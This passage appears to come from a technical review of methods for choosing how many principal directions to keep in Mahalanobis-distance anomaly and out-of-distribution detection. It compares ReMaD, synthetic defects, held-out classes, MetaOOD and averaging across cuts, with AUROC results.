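*ReMaD* (short for Reduced-rank Mahalanobis Distance) uses a fixed-share rule with a switch. The method is for people who apply a large pre-trained network to new images without training it further. Such a network computes many features that the new images barely use, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the small variations in them. ReMaD therefore drops trailing directions of the within-class covariance, as follows:

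1. Find the direction at which the cumulative variance reaches 95%.
2. Divide the variance of this direction by the largest variance.
3. If the result is at least 0.01, cut there. If it is smaller, continue until the cumulative variance reaches 99%.

The rule is meant to stop early when the tail of the spectrum is still thick, because keeping 99% of the variance would then include many noisy directions. In the worked spectrum, the fifth direction has a variance of 3 and brings the total to 95% of the variance. Since 3/50 = 0.06, the rule stops at five directions.

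The switch depends on the shape of the spectrum. If each variance is a fixed fraction of the one before, the direction at the 95% point has at least about 5% of the largest variance, however slowly the spectrum falls, so the rule always stops at 95%. It continues to 99% when a few large variances are followed by many small ones. For example, with 768 variances in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a 95% cut would keep 12 directions, but the rule continues to 99% and keeps 56.

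The experiments used three CLIP-type networks, which learn from images paired with captions. The table gives AUROC averaged over all three.

| ID data | Near-OOD, Mahalanobis | Near-OOD, ReMaD | Far-OOD, Mahalanobis | Far-OOD, ReMaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| MIDOG (cells) | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

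ReMaD beat the plain distance in 22 of the 24 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The gain averaged 4 percentage points on ImageNet-1K but only 0.4 on each of the other datasets. Even on ImageNet-1K, FPR95 for near-OOD data hardly changed.

Lakkapragada and colleagues had found the opposite on ImageNet-1K, where PCA made the Mahalanobis distance worse. Their ResNet-50 was trained to classify ImageNet images, whereas the CLIP networks were trained on general images and captions. The CLIP networks may therefore have more directions along which ImageNet images barely vary, so dropping those directions would help more.

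Removing trailing directions helped these networks, but the paper reports only one m for each network and dataset, so the results can't establish whether the rule finds a good m. A fixed 90% might have worked as well. The comparison also leaves out shrinkage, the relative distance and scaling to unit length, all of which can reduce the same noise without dropping directions.

ReMaD works if anomalies differ from normal images in the directions in which normal images vary most. Janiak and colleagues found a clear exception in the vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which detected anomalies best with mainly the trailing directions. MIDOG may be another exception, because in *MaRS*, images of breast cell samples deviated relatively more from MIDOG images in low-variance residual directions. However, ReMaD's far-OOD test for MIDOG includes the same cell samples, and every network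 scored above 0.99 after the cut. The leading directions must therefore have contained enough signal to detect these easy images, but they may not contain enough for subtler anomalies.

### Artificial defects

The most promising method in Jiang and colleagues' study uses artificial defects. They created these with the procedure from DRAEM, a defect detector trained partly on images of defect-free products with irregular patches of texture pasted in. For each m, they divided each altered image's anomaly score by its original's score and added up the ratios.

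The resulting curve had a clear turning point, so they also plotted its rate of change. For hazelnuts, this rate followed the AUROC curve well at levels three to seven of the network. They concluded that even these simple defects were a better guide to m than the rules based on normal images alone.

Altering the same normal images used to estimate the covariance could bias such a procedure. Their distances are too small, especially in the trailing directions, so almost any change to an image would raise its score there, whether or not the change resembles a defect. Altering held-out normal images would avoid this.

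*Feature Selection for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization Using Synthetic Defects* (Heckler and König, 2024) selects features by their performance on a synthetic validation set. The selected features did better than both features from single layers and a combination of features from several layers. The experiment concerned the choice of layers, not the number of principal directions, but it supports the idea that artificial defects can guide choices that have to work on real defects.

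This method assumes that real defects change the features in much the same way as artificial ones. A pasted patch introduces a texture that defect-free products lack, so choosing m with such patches may favour the trailing directions. The detector might then miss defects that exaggerate normal variation. Developers can test for this by generating several kinds of defect and choosing m separately for each. If the values differ widely, no single m will reliably detect every kind.

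### Leaving out known classes

When the ID data have many classes, some of them can stand in for anomalies. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, developed this idea into the following procedure:

1. Set aside some classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the others.
2. Treat images from the classes set aside as OOD and images from the other classes as ID. Draw several balanced samples of both.
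3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes.
4. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC across all the networks and samples.
5. Try different numbers of classes to set aside, and compare the resulting settings on fresh samples.
6. Use the best settings with the original network, which has learned all the classes.

The retraining takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and his co-authors set aside one to five classes and made ten random choices for each number, which required training 50 networks. CIFAR-100 took 80 networks and ImageNet-1K took 30 for each network type. They report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, but warn that the method could take too much computation for large language models or networks that label every pixel.

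They tuned only K for the KNN detector, and between one and seven settings for four detectors that reshape the features before computing a score. They did not tune the number of dimensions m, and none of the detectors used the Mahalanobis distance. The results therefore show how well simulated anomalies can replace real ones in general, but not how well they work for choosing m.

The table compares this procedure with two substitutes for OOD data that are easier to produce: images of random noise, and ID images with small changes designed to raise the network's error. It gives the AUROC of KNN and of PLF, the detector with seven settings, averaged over the OOD collections. Both detectors ran on a ResNet.

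| Detector | ID data | Noise | Altered ID images | Classes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | CIFAR-100 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| KNN | ImageNet-200 | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.875 |
| KNN | ImageNet-1K | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
| PLF | ImageNet-200 | 0.815 | 0.803 | 0.871 |
| PLF | ImageNet-1K | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.864 |

Leaving out classes helped PLF much more than KNN, probably because a detector with seven settings can adapt in more ways to the wrong kind of anomaly. (The paper says the procedure gave the best PLF result on all five OOD collections for ImageNet-1K with this network, but its results show this for only three.) Tuning on noise worked poorly in several cases and made KNN 11 percentage points worse on ImageNet-1K. Tuning a single number like m allows less freedom than tuning seven settings, so the KNN results may better indicate how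 much choosing m this way could help.

Mondal and colleagues also compared their results with detectors tuned on the real OOD data that *OpenOOD v1.5* provides for this purpose. On the two ImageNet datasets, leaving out classes gave better near-OOD results in eight of ten comparisons but worse far-OOD results in all ten, by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points. This pattern is plausible because a class left out of ImageNet is a near-OOD class. However, the far-OOD comparison is somewhat unfair because the real tuning images came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD test collections.

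The algorithm draws its simulated ID images from the network's training images. With the Mahalanobis distance, this would make trailing directions look more useful than they are, for the same reason as with artificial defects. The ID images used to choose m should therefore be new to both the network and the detector.

The best m may also depend on the number of classes. The means of ten classes span up to nine dimensions, but if five classes are set aside, the means of the rest span at most four. An m that suits a network trained on five classes could therefore be too small for the one trained on all ten. Setting aside only a few classes at a time reduces this problem.

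The procedure takes much less computation when a developer uses a pre-trained network without further training, as in *ReMaD*. The network never learned the ID classes as such, so the developer only has to leave some of them out when computing the class means and the covariance. This shortcut would be misleading with a network trained on all the classes, because it has already learned to separate the ones that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

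The method assumes that future anomalies will resemble unseen classes from the same source. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the leading directions would probably work best for detecting the left-out classes, as they did for CIFAR-10 images. Choosing the number of dimensions using those classes could remove directions that would reveal a camera fault or an entirely different kind of image. The method also needs several known classes, which a detector for defective bottles doesn't have.

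Even real examples of anomalies don't remove the need for such an assumption, since selection can overfit to the anomalies used to guide it. Krumpl and colleagues make this point about detectors that use OOD data to weight the layers of a network. They instead estimate everything from ID data and keep a fixed configuration, which was reasonable for their detector because its results changed little with m.

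### Borrowing a choice from earlier datasets

A developer can also look at what worked on similar datasets. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates this for choosing among 11 detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, KNN and ViM. A language model turns a short description of each dataset and detector into a vector. A second model, trained on past results with CIFAR-10 as ID data, predicts a detector's AUROC from these vectors.

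MetaOOD's predictions were tested on 24 new pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The detectors it chose had a better average rank than those chosen by any of the 11 alternative selection methods, which included random choice and always using the same popular detector. The advantage over always using the detector with the best past average was statistically significant (p = 0.018). But many of the 24 pairs share the same ID dataset, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests.

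GPT-4o mini, a general language model, also did reasonably well when it chose from the descriptions without any past results. It picked the OpenMax detector every time, so a good default may provide much of the benefit of such a system.

In principle, the 11 candidates could be 11 values of m, but Qin and colleagues did not test this. Their method also uses a description of the test data, including the OOD images, and a developer usually can't write that description in advance. They acknowledge that the method may work less well when there are few past datasets or when those datasets are unlike the new one.

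Values of m from earlier work seem particularly hard to reuse. The number of directions needed for good detection varied widely between the networks that Janiak and colleagues tested, and the best number also changed between test sets in the liver experiments. Anyone who reuses a value of m has to assume that the network, the ID data and the likely anomalies all resemble the earlier case.

### Averaging over several cuts

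A detector can average the distances for several values of m instead of relying on one. With PCA, each distance uses the first m directions, so later directions count in fewer of the distances. On the worked spectrum, averaging the squared distances for m = 5, 7 and 10 gives the first five directions full weight, the next two a weight of 2/3 and the last three a weight of 1/3. This reduces the influence of the later directions, much as shrinkage does.

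Dividing each distance by its standard deviation on held-out ID inputs before averaging puts the distances on a common scale. Without this scaling, squared distances over many directions would dominate the average because they vary more.

We can use the assumptions behind the AUROC formula to estimate the gains and losses from averaging. Suppose there are 100 directions and an anomaly has a squared shift of 20, either in the first 10 directions or somewhere in the other 90.

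| Score | Shift in the first 10 | Shift in the other 90 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| m = 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average of both | 0.95 | 0.72 |

If the guess behind m = 10 is right, averaging lowers AUROC by about a percentage point. If it is wrong, the detector still works, though less well than with all 100 directions. If we consider both cases equally likely, averaging has the highest expected AUROC, at 0.84, compared with 0.82 for m = 100 and 0.73 for m = 10.

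Averaging over PCA cuts alone always gives the leading directions the most weight, so it may miss anomalies in the trailing directions. If such anomalies are possible, the average should also include an NPCA distance.

Other kinds of averages have had mixed results. Rippel and colleagues added up the distances from nine network levels, and the sum lost little from a severe NPCA cut that clearly hurt several single levels. But when Qin and colleagues averaged the scores of all 11 detectors in their tests, the average did poorly. They suspect that consistently weak detectors pulled it down. An average over values of m could suffer in the same way if it includes values that are almost certainly too small.
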